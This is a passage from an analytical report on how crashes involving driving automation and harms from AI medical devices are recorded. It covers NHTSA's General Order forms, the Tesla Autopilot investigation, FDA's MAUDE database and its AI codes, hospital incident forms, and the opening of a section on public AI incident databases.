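The form has four fields that directly concern the automated system: the type of system engaged, its version, whether it was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA's *Incident Report Form*, the guide to the 2021 form, gives instructions for each. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the 2023 version.

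For the type of system, the company selects "ADAS", "ADS" or "Unknown, see Narrative", according to the highest level engaged at any time in the window. "ADS" covers Levels 3 to 5, so a private car whose driver must be ready to take over gets the same code as a robotaxi with nobody in it. The code doesn't show when in the window the system was on. NHTSA reports that under earlier versions of the order, some companies classified Level 2 systems as ADS and some classified ADS as Level 2, and that it is working with them to correct the records.

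The 2021 form had a single field for hardware and software version numbers. The 2023 form had separate fields for the system, the hardware and the software, which would let an investigator notice that crashes began after a particular update. In 2025 NHTSA cut fields that it considered not "safety critical". The only version field left seems to be "automation feature version", which the order describes as a trade name or other designator. If companies enter only a trade name, NHTSA will have to ask them which software was running. The separate field for whether the car had an ADS was probably cut too, since NHTSA used to sort its charts by that field and now sorts them by the system engaged. If so, the form still records whether an ADS was engaged but no longer whether one was present.

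A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as divided highways in dry weather. The company reports whether the car was within its ODD by answering yes, no or unknown, and explains a no or unknown in the narrative. The answers can reveal that drivers are using a system where it doesn't work well. But the company defines the domain itself, and a company that defines it loosely can answer yes more often. A car can also be outside its domain for reasons unrelated to the crash.

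The 2021 instructions require the company's narrative to list the features engaged before the incident and describe any disengagement leading up to it. The published files allow up to 4,000 characters for the narrative, enough for a detailed account. Other fields supply indirect evidence, such as the car's speed and movement before the crash, whether anyone was responsible for driving, and whether video or data from the car's recorder exist.

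A company may claim that three of the four fields about the machine contain confidential business information: the version, the ODD answer and the narrative. It must tick a box and send a supporting request, and in the narrative it must also bracket the passages it wants withheld. NHTSA keeps the information out of the public files until its chief counsel rules on the request. The agency's own investigators can still read everything, so the redactions barely hinder their search for defects. Outside researchers, however, may see only the fourth field, which may contain just the word "ADAS".

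The 2021 and 2023 forms have no field for what the system contributed to the crash, and nothing in the text of the 2025 order suggests that NHTSA has added one. The order mentions contribution only in its definition of a crash. A company may have to decide whether its car contributed to know whether to report, but it can record that judgement only in the narrative. It has little reason to volunteer there that its product helped cause a death.

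### Two invented crashes

Suppose a Level 2 car is steering itself along a highway at 65 miles per hour. The driver takes over to change lanes, drives by hand for 12 seconds, and runs into a van that has slowed for traffic. Only the van's airbag goes off, and nobody goes to hospital.

The carmaker must report the crash if it learns of it, because the system was engaged within the 30 seconds before the crash and an airbag deployment in any vehicle is enough. It may not learn of the crash, since the airbag was in somebody else's van. If the owner phones a week later and mentions the driver assistance, the company then has five days to file a report listing "ADAS" as the system engaged. The code would be the same if the system had been steering at impact. On a police form based on NHTSA's model, the officer could correctly enter "no automation" as the level engaged for the same crash, so an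 analyst comparing the two records might conclude that one was wrong.

Whether the system contributed depends on what happened before the driver took over. The system may have been following traffic normally and played no part in the crash. It may instead have let the gap to the vehicle ahead shrink, or the driver may have been looking away for a minute and taken over without understanding the traffic. A good narrative would show which of these happened. If the only serious consequence had been that the van was towed, the company would have had to report the crash in 2024 but not today.

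In the second crash, another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi that is under the control of its ADS. The crash causes $800 in damage but no injury, airbag deployment or tow-away. It meets none of the criteria for a five-day report. It doesn't qualify for a monthly report either, because the damage is below $1,000, the robotaxi was not the only vehicle, and it did not hit anything. The company files nothing, whereas under the 2023 version it would have filed a monthly report.

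Small changes to the facts would require the company to report the crash. A repair estimate of $1,100 would be enough, as would any amount of damage if the robotaxi had rolled forward and touched the other car. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), points out that even a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with ADS sensors, so many crashes of this kind probably still have to be reported.

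This exclusion is harmless if the robotaxi was waiting at a red light, but not if it had stopped in a moving lane because its software mistook a plastic bag for an obstacle. AAMVA objects that the rule treats crashes as uninformative when the other vehicle hit the automated one, although an ADS that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect. It adds that patterns of minor failures can be early signs of a serious one. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while a car is stationary. It replies that companies must still report the severe cases, and that after reviewing thousands of reports it considers minor "fender benders" less likely to lead to action. The agency knows which reports have helped its investigators, so its judgement deserves some weight. Still, a single code for why the vehicle was stationary might have let NHTSA filter out the uninformative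 reports and keep the rest.

### How a company learns of a crash

Telematics, the data that a car automatically sends to its maker, can alert the company to a crash within minutes, but companies vary widely in how much they receive. ADS vehicles tend to have many sensors and good data links. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that their makers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company with better telematics can therefore report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

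Differences in how carmakers learn of crashes could greatly distort comparisons between them. Two carmakers' Level 2 cars might each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year. If one carmaker learned of 800 through telematics and the other learned of 100 from customers, the first carmaker's cars would appear eight times as dangerous because it knew about more of its crashes.

Tesla has unusually good telematics, but NHTSA found gaps there too. Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat belt tensioner, fires, and only if the car has mobile coverage and its antenna survives. NHTSA calculates that airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. Most of the other 82% would not meet the General Order's severity thresholds for Level 2, so the figure overstates the problem for the order. The gap matters when a crash meets those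 thresholds without setting off any device, for example when a car hits a cyclist or sends someone to hospital. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telematics.

Most of the other Level 2 makers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. Ford is the best-documented case. NTSB counted 35 Level 2 reports from Ford between July 2021 and December 2025. The source was the driver or a representative of the driver in 16 reports and unknown in 11. Two reports listed telematics as the source, but according to the description in one of them, the driver had reported the crash. Ford's telematics did not transmit basic signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

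In the two fatal crashes that NTSB investigated, both in early 2024, Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second a month later when NTSB investigators contacted it. If a carmaker can miss two fatal crashes for that long, it has probably missed less serious ones altogether. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on these crashes are "likely not comprehensive". It has since recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of any crash that meets the order's criteria (recommendation H-26-2). That would fix much of the problem for new cars, but not for the millions already on the road.

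For comparison, NHTSA gathered 510 Tesla incidents through the order from August 2022 to August 2023. These counts do not show how much of the gap between Tesla and Ford comes from telematics, how much from the number of cars and the miles they drove with the system on, and how much from the systems themselves. NHTSA argues that telematics does not fully account for the difference between Tesla and other makers, but it based its case against Autopilot on details of individual crashes rather than on a comparison of counts.

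A company that has the crash data may still report late. In a separate audit of Tesla, NHTSA found numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes. The agency sought to learn what had caused the delays and whether other reports were still missing.

### From crash reports to the Autopilot recall

The Autopilot investigation shows how NHTSA uses the reports and how much work remains after a company files one. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They studied 446 in detail, using onboard video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. The other 510 were the incidents reported under the General Order, and for those they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some. Where they had neither, they used the narrative's list of available material to decide how much to trust their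 assessment.

All 510 crashes came in through a system for reporting crashes with driving automation engaged, but someone still had to work out, case by case, whether the automation had anything to do with the crash. Only 216 fell into one of the three patterns that became the case against Autopilot. Another 82 were the other vehicle's fault, 65 had too little evidence to judge, and 50 were unrelated or did not involve full Autopilot engagement. Most of the rest involved the beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA counted separately.

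Across both groups, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering.

Some of the strongest evidence was how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver watching the road, which the form does not include. Investigators could determine this for 109 of the frontal crashes in the detailed group, and in 59 of them the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. The drivers mostly braked late or not at all. Many of these crashes would appear on a police form only as driver inattention, but NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive while encouraging them to trust it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled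 about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA later opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

The General Order therefore served its main purpose here by supplying cases quickly enough to extend an investigation already under way. Its biases had limited effect because investigators examined what happened in each crash, though the same 510 reports would have been a poor basis for calculating a crash rate.

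### The 2026 comments and NHTSA's replies

In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on collecting the reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and left the order unchanged.

The most detailed criticism of the data came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), which had used them to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, one of several attempts to derive crash rates from the order. The institute first discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving the vehicle manually, or there was no crash. It then discarded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those people typically report to police. About 165 of every 1,000 records would remain after both steps.

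The 835 discarded reports could still be useful for other purposes. A crash just after a person took over from the system complicates a comparison with human drivers, but it may be what a defect investigator wants to see. The 2025 threshold for minor damage should have removed some of the least serious events, although IIHS doubts whether the new data match police-reported crashes.

IIHS asked that companies report the miles their fleets drove each month in each location, give the exact SAE level instead of using one code for Levels 3 and 4, and record the level in use immediately before impact as well as within the 30 seconds. These three additions would help most with understanding the machine's part. IIHS also asked for one up-to-date record per crash, a marker for whether the report came under the five-day or the monthly rule, and an end to the redaction of whole narratives.

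NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism and not currently a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it can request mileage or the exact level when it follows up a crash. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out mileage, at least for private cars, but a weaker one for leaving out the exact level, which the company already knows and could report with one extra code. NHTSA defended the 30-second window but gave no specific reply on the state just before impact. It could keep that window as the trigger and add a field for what was running just before impact. In the invented highway crash, that field would have shown that the driver had control.

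The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because such features were available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025 and companies have to check every crash they hear about. It also proposed excluding minor damage, counting business days rather than calendar days, and cutting the window to five seconds to match a United Nations regulation. NHTSA rejected all of these proposals. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, which the Autopilot case supports, and that a large change to the window would make trends harder to compare with earlier years. Of the 55 accidental disengagements in the Autopilot evidence, a five-second window would have caught the 43 that led to a crash within five seconds but could have missed the other 12.

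The Alliance also complained that the data are of little use for analysis because they lack context such as the number of vehicles or miles travelled. The complaint is correct, and the mileage reports that IIHS requested would partly address it.

Consumer Reports argued that a company able to receive crash data from its cars should have a duty to identify crashes rather than wait to be told about them. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not only telematics. This doesn't meet the objection, because a broad definition helps only if some information reaches the company, and in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes none did for weeks. Consumer Reports also wanted companies to redact crash narratives rarely, if ever. NHTSA said that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing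 what companies had marked confidential.

AAMVA asked for a field showing whether an ADS was within its operational design domain, and NHTSA pointed out that the form already has one. Several commenters wanted independent checks of the reports, but NHTSA declined because verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints.

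Some states collect their own reports, and California's are the best known. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies testing automated vehicles to report collisions within ten days, on a form that records whether the vehicle was in autonomous or conventional mode. The companies have also filed annual reports of the miles driven in autonomous mode and of disengagements, when the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The mileage provides a denominator for calculating rates, which the federal order lacks. Disengagements don't measure harm directly, though, and a cautious test driver who takes over early will produce more of them than a careless one. The state proposed revising these rules in 2025, so the current requirements may differ. NHTSA encourages states to align their reports with the federal ones where the two overlap.

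NHTSA plans to turn the General Order into a permanent regulation, but it had not published a proposed rule by late May 2026. The current order was issued on 24 April 2025 and lasts three years, so the duty to report will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA adopts a rule or extends the order again.

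## Medical device reports and hospital incident forms

Makers of medical devices, like the car companies under the General Order, write most of the official reports about their own products. In the United States they send these reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers filed 4.4 million first reports from September 2019 to December 2022, according to Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, a news report on a study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues. The devices range from hip implants to software that looks for tumours in scans.

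The form has detailed codes for what went wrong with a device, which police crash forms lack. But it has no field for whether the device uses AI, and it works much better for reporting a broken part than a wrong prediction.

### How a report reaches MAUDE

A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that poor design, faulty manufacture, bad labelling and user error can all be factors in a reportable event. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act quickly to protect the public.

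Hospitals and other "user facilities" have narrower duties. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, they must report device-related deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors, patients and relatives can report if they choose. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers. Usually a nurse or patient complains to the company, an employee there decides whether the complaint meets the reporting trigger, and if it does, the company writes the report.

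The mandatory form, MedWatch form 3500A, has a field for the type of event, with the choices death, injury, malfunction and other. The reporter also picks codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient, and describes the event in a narrative. The manufacturer can add a second narrative with the results of its investigation. Other fields cover the device's brand, model, lot number and operator, and whether the manufacturer was able to examine the device. FDA's list of the public fields includes none for the software version, though a lot number or other identifier may sometimes contain it.

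People file a device report only if they suspect the device, so they don't file one when a patient seems to have got worse from natural causes. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a systematic review, lists among the reasons for under-reporting a failure to recognise the link with a device, not knowing how to report, and a general habit of not reporting.

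MAUDE also lacks any measure of exposure. FDA therefore warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices. (Statisticians do search such data for devices with an unusually large share of one problem, a method called disproportionality analysis, but a result only suggests where to look.)

The TruDi Navigation System, a sinus surgery device, had been on the market for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Until then FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation. Tom's Hardware puts the later total at 100 incidents. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the algorithm made the device less safe. The later period was longer, surgeons may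 have used the device more often, and the totals don't show how many of the incidents involved the algorithm.

### The codes that name AI

FDA shares its adverse event codes with the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* explains that the codes are divided into seven sets, each arranged as a tree from general to specific, and that every FDA code matches one IMDRF code. FDA no longer adds codes when manufacturers ask for them, so manufacturers have to apply to the IMDRF, which revises the sets about once a year.

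Two IMDRF/FDA codes name AI. Both date from March 2022, according to Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates*, the company's notes on its reporting software. One is a finding that a manufacturer can enter after an investigation, "Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified". The other is a conclusion about the root cause, "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process". FDA's definition of the conclusion covers the datasets as well as the process, according to CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms.

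These codes fit a model that learned from the wrong data or that its maker tested badly, but they fit less well when a hospital uses a sound model on patients it was never meant for, or when a doctor trusts it too much. A manufacturer must also trace the failure to training or validation before using them, which many investigations will never do.

In February 2026 the IMDRF published a coding guide with worked examples, one of which involves AI. In it, software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays misses a case in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease. Treatment is delayed, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The investigation finds that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the software classified certain shadows as normal variation. The table shows the codes IMDRF (2026) gives for this case, next to FDA's list of what the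 public can see.

| Code set | Codes for the missed pneumonia | In FDA's list of public fields |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result | Yes |
| Device component | Computer software | No |
| Type of investigation | Review of the event log; analysis of information from the user | No |
| Investigation findings | AI training/validation problem identified | No |
| Investigation conclusion | Cause traced to AI training/validation process | No |
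| Clinical signs and conditions | Pneumonia | Yes |
| Health impact | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, and worsening disease | No |

Someone searching MAUDE by code would therefore find a false negative result and a patient with pneumonia. A chemical test kit that missed an infection could get the same problem code. The brand name or the narrative might still reveal the AI, but FDA's list of public fields leaves out the sets containing the two codes that regulators created for that purpose. Those two codes may well help FDA's own staff.

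In the example, the fault appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. None of the codes in the IMDRF's answer records the update, although it may be the most useful fact for a hospital deciding whether to go back to version 2.2.

The 2025 and 2026 revisions seem to have changed little for AI. The 2025 revision added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. The additions probably included nothing that fits an AI failure better than the two codes from 2022, since the February 2026 guide still relies on those codes. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the working group received 380 requests for the 2026 revision and accepted 128 changes. IMDRF's release notes (2026) show no new codes for device problems or conclusions. The two new codes for findings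 appear from their numbers to be subtypes of "No Device Problem Found".

The group did reword the general code for software problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that category as covering both written programs and AI systems, so a search for it would mix AI failures with ordinary bugs.

Recording whether a device uses AI in a separate field might be better than adding a problem code for AI. "False negative result" describes well what the device did, and analysts would lose that information if reporters replaced it with "AI error". FDA already keeps a list of AI-enabled devices, so its software could probably fill in the separate field from the device's clearance number without asking the reporter.

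### How many reports concern AI

Without such a field, researchers start with a list of AI devices and search MAUDE for each device's name or clearance number. Researchers have reached quite different totals this way.

Babic and colleagues began with the roughly 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Biomerieux's laboratory system, which identifies microbes by mass spectrometry, has 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app, has 275. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product codes account for 82%.

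Most of these reports have little to do with how a model learned or what it predicted. Many of the microbe misidentifications seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles that the system compares samples with. Many of the glucose reports describe user errors, such as using an expired test strip. Babic and colleagues stress that the two products are not necessarily worse than others, since their makers may report problems more diligently.

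Whether a glucose monitor belongs in such a study is also debatable. Other researchers who searched MAUDE up to October 2021 excluded glucose meters because the approval documents gave no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning. This left 266 reports on 25 devices. One mammography system accounted for 184 of them, mostly because of mechanical problems such as parts moving when they shouldn't have. In 82% of the 266 reports, the main problem was in capturing the data, before any algorithm processed it. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 reports, about 9%.

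Very few reports in the database as a whole are about standalone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports for 2015 to 2019, of which 215 had a product code for software that is itself a medical device. The 215 exclude reports about software inside other equipment.

Most AI devices have no reports. Of the 691 that FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 (5.2%) had any, covering 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Ren and colleagues found reports in MAUDE for 52 of 903 devices (5.8%). The lack of reports doesn't show that the other 94% or so are safe. Some had only just reached the market, some may have few users, and some may give wrong answers that nobody traces back to them.

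*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) tested whether such reports could support a national programme on AI and patient safety. Of the 429 reports on AI devices it examined, 108 (25.2%) described a problem potentially related to the AI, and 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from near zero, if the AI played no part in any of the 108, to about 60%, if it played a part in all of them and in all the unclear cases. By comparison, NHTSA's investigators lacked the evidence to judge only 13% of the Tesla crashes reported under the General Order.

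### Deaths filed as something else

Reporters sometimes file a death under the wrong type of event, even though the field has four choices and one of them is death. Researchers sampled MAUDE reports that described a death and found that reporters had filed 23% of them under another type. An analyst who selected only the reports marked "death" would have missed these.

This is partly a matter of definition. FDA wants a report classed as a death only if the reporter believes the device caused or may have contributed to the death. A narrative can mention a death unrelated to the device, so some of the 23% may be correctly classified under that rule. However, the person applying the rule usually works for the manufacturer and often has limited evidence. The field therefore usually records what the company believes about its product rather than what happened to the patient.

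Reports can also link a device to a death it didn't cause. Babic and colleagues found two reports marked as deaths among their 943, both about the glucose monitor. In one, a woman called to report that her husband had died, but his death turned out to be unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. Counting the reports marked as deaths would wrongly attribute two deaths to AI devices.

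Separate fields for whether the patient died and whether the reporter suspects the device would solve most of this problem. MAUDE's field for the patient's outcome records the outcome "attributed to" the event, so it includes the same judgement about cause.

The category "malfunction" is also too broad. It covers 91% of the reports in the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, compared with 77% for devices without AI, and combines trivial failures with alarming ones. The only two reports on a system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely were both classed as malfunctions, and in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure might seriously harm another patient.

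All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. Locations are usually missing across MAUDE, but their absence probably does more damage here, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients or scanners.

Even the number of reports is an unreliable measure, because FDA lets some manufacturers combine many malfunctions in one summary report. Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, of which 552 were eligible for this. MAUDE has a field for the number of events in each report, and a careful analyst would add up those numbers instead of counting reports.

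### Late reports

Everhart and colleagues checked how long manufacturers took to file 4.4 million first reports. Of these, 71% arrived within the 30 days allowed, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates, such as an FDA receipt date earlier than the date the company learned of the event. Manufacturers may have spent some of the delay checking the facts, though the rules allow no extra time for that.

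Three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Late reports also often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor had a steady flow of punctual reports throughout the period, but all its late reports appeared in the month its maker announced a recall. Those late reports made up 7% of all the late reports in the study.

Such a batch would look like a sudden failure in a plot of the reports by the date FDA received them. Plotting by the date of the event would avoid this, but a third of the AI reports lack that date. Delay matters more for software than for most devices, because the maker may have replaced the faulty version before anyone outside the company hears about the fault. The study covered all medical devices, so it doesn't show whether makers of AI devices are better or worse than the rest.

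### Errors of the device and errors of use

The researchers also sorted the 266 reports by whether the main problem was in the device or in how somebody used it. They put 248 down to the device and only 18 (7%) to its use. But patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems and only 33 of the 248 device problems, so the risk of harm was about four times as high for use problems.

The reporting rules could produce much of this difference. A manufacturer has to report a harmless malfunction if it might be dangerous next time, and most of the device problems were of this kind. A doctor who misreads a program's result and corrects the mistake a minute later has no malfunction to report. Harmless errors of use are therefore likely to be missing from the reports, which would make errors of use look more dangerous than they are. It seems safer to conclude that errors of use can do serious harm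 than that they are four times as harmful as device problems.

Device faults and errors of use are also hard to tell apart. Five of the reports concerned people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed their heart rhythm as "normal". The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and this limit was stated in its instructions. The manufacturer classed these cases as errors of use. That is correct in the sense that the device worked as designed, but a frightened person with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong.

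Babic and colleagues give an invented example with the same difficulty. A program for diabetes risk reports its result as log odds, which statisticians use but most doctors don't. A score of 2 means a probability of 88%, and a score of −2 means 12%. Doctors might often misjudge the risk even though the software calculated it correctly every time, and no manufacturer would call their mistakes a malfunction.

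The IMDRF's conclusion codes include one between the two, "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse", which the coding guide applies to a patient who put too much weight on a leg with a metal plate in it, against medical advice. The heart monitor cases might fit there. But this is another conclusion code, so it isn't on FDA's list of public fields, and the manufacturer, which has an interest in blaming the user, again chooses whether to apply it.

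In another case, a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries gave a reassuring result for a patient who later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The maker, HeartFlow, reported the event as an injury and traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the software was not at fault. This seems too strict, since user error can make an event reportable and a false result can harm a patient even when a person introduced the mistake. The form needs to record both the injury and the analyst's part in it.

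Reported usage problems may also be an early sign that a device will be recalled. Ren and colleagues sorted reports and safety notices by IMDRF category and compared them with 43 recalls. Devices with reported usage problems had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, and devices whose reports had the code for insufficient information had about 3.1 times the hazard. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.97 to 10.71 and 0.90 to 12.87. The analysis also doesn't appear to separate problems reported before a recall from those reported after it, and a recall can prompt people to report problems.

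### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

The form was developed for physical devices. If an infusion pump's casing cracks and the drug leaks, a nurse can see the crack, note the time and send the pump back to its maker. The fields for the lot number, expiry date and return of the device are useful because the maker can examine the pump and compare it with others from the same batch.

A missed tumour leaves much less evidence. In a hypothetical case, a program checks a woman's mammogram and flags nothing. The radiologist looks at the scan, agrees, and sends her home. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a new scan shows cancer. To her family doctor, the cancer seems to have developed since the last check, as many do. If somebody goes back to the first scan and finds a faint shadow, they will naturally conclude that the radiologist missed it.

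The program was in use and may have contributed. The radiologist might have looked longer at the shadow if the program had marked it, or if there had been no program to rely on. But the hospital may not have kept the program's output, and nobody has a reason to ask for it. Even a doctor who suspected the program would struggle to call this a malfunction. If the maker's tests showed that the program finds 90% of tumours, it is expected to miss one in ten.

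If the hospital then replaces its scanners and the images look slightly different, the program might find only 80% of cancers instead of 90%. Among 50 women with cancer in a year, it would miss ten instead of five. Nobody could tell which five misses were due to the change, because each would look like the misses the hospital had already accepted. No single case would justify a report, and the harm would be obvious only to someone who counted the misses among all 50 women.

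Babic and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the program may still be right, because it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. A form for individual events can record any one of these cases but can't show the pattern across all 100.

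They describe two ways accuracy can slip over time. In *covariate shift*, the patients change, for example when a program that learned from younger men is used on older ones. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same test results no longer mean the same thing. In both cases, there is no single day on which the device broke.

Judging by recalls, makers do seem to discover wrong results in other ways. A study summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* found 182 recall events for 60 of 950 AI devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Only a small minority of the 266 reports to MAUDE involved errors by the algorithm. The two studies covered different devices and used different categories, so the contrast is only suggestive,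 but we would expect it if individual reports are a poor way to find wrong predictions.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send FDA an update every three months if they have changed the training data significantly or if the conditions of use have changed. The same update could cover tests for whether similar patients get similar results. These updates would show drift much better than a form about one patient. But a manufacturer often doesn't know which patients turned out to have cancer. Hospitals would have to match the program's outputs with later diagnoses, which takes staff and time, and neither FDA nor the manufacturer can do it for them. Regulators are at least looking beyond the single report. In February 2026, Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on monitoring AI devices after sale, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation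 Report*.

### Hospital incident forms

Hospitals also collect their own incident reports, which start with what happened to the patient rather than with a product. A nurse can report a fall, a wrong dose or a late diagnosis without suspecting any device. Hospital forms resemble police crash reports in this respect, but staff report only some incidents, so the totals can't be used to calculate a rate.

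The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, a voluntary set of standard questions and definitions. Hospitals can use them to send comparable reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse the reports in confidence. A report can describe an incident that reached a patient, a near miss or an unsafe condition.

The hospital formats classify software as a kind of device, under the heading of health information technology. This heading covers electronic records and programs that advise doctors, and its possible problems include lost data, wrong calculations and inappropriate alerts. A reporter could describe the missed pneumonia under this heading. But the categories largely predate today's AI tools, and they don't distinguish between programs that learned from data and programs that follow fixed rules. Confidentiality probably encourages staff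 to be frank, but it also prevents outside researchers from searching the narratives for mentions of AI, which they can do in MAUDE.

NHS England runs a single national service for England, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which succeeded the National Reporting and Learning System. Staff can record incidents, risks and examples of good care. The form covers what was involved in an incident, including medical devices and IT systems, and has space for a narrative. As with the Common Formats, the designers did not build the form around a separate question about AI, so an analyst looking for AI cases would have to search the narratives.

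Hospital incident forms have the advantage of covering tools outside device regulation. AI note-taking software is probably the most common example. It listens to a consultation and drafts the record for the doctor to check and sign. In the United States, software that only helps with records generally does not count as a medical device, so its maker has no duty to file a MedWatch report when the software makes a mistake. In England, some of these tools do count as devices, depending on what they do with the conversation. A hospital form can cover them either way, because staff report threats to patient safety regardless of the type of product involved.

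People filling in a form may not think to mention the software. In a hypothetical case, a patient tells her doctor that penicillin gives her hives. The note-taking software leaves this out of its draft, and the doctor, who is running late, signs it. Two days later a colleague reads the note, sees no allergy and prescribes penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction but recovers.

The nurse who reports this will almost certainly file it as a medication incident. She enters the drug, the dose and the reaction, and writes that the allergy was not in the notes. Her report is accurate, but it suggests that the first doctor forgot to ask about the allergy or to write it down. The form may well have an option for IT systems, but she has no reason to tick it, because the note has a doctor's name at the bottom and she can't tell that software wrote it. A line in the note saying so would at least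 give her a reason.

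## Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect accounts of harm in which a journalist, lawyer or victim has publicly reported that an AI system was involved. A police or hospital form can miss the system's role because the person filling it in may not know about it, as when a nurse doesn't know that software wrote a note. The databases, by contrast, include an incident only if somebody has already mentioned AI. Readers still can't be sure whether the system really contributed to the harm, or how many similar cases nobody heard of.

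The best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit; the AIAAIC Repository, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"; and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a source to the AIID, such as a news article, a lawsuit or an official notice. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already in the database. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and leaves the event out if the harm would probably have happened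 in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and editors record allegations without trying to settle every factual dispute.

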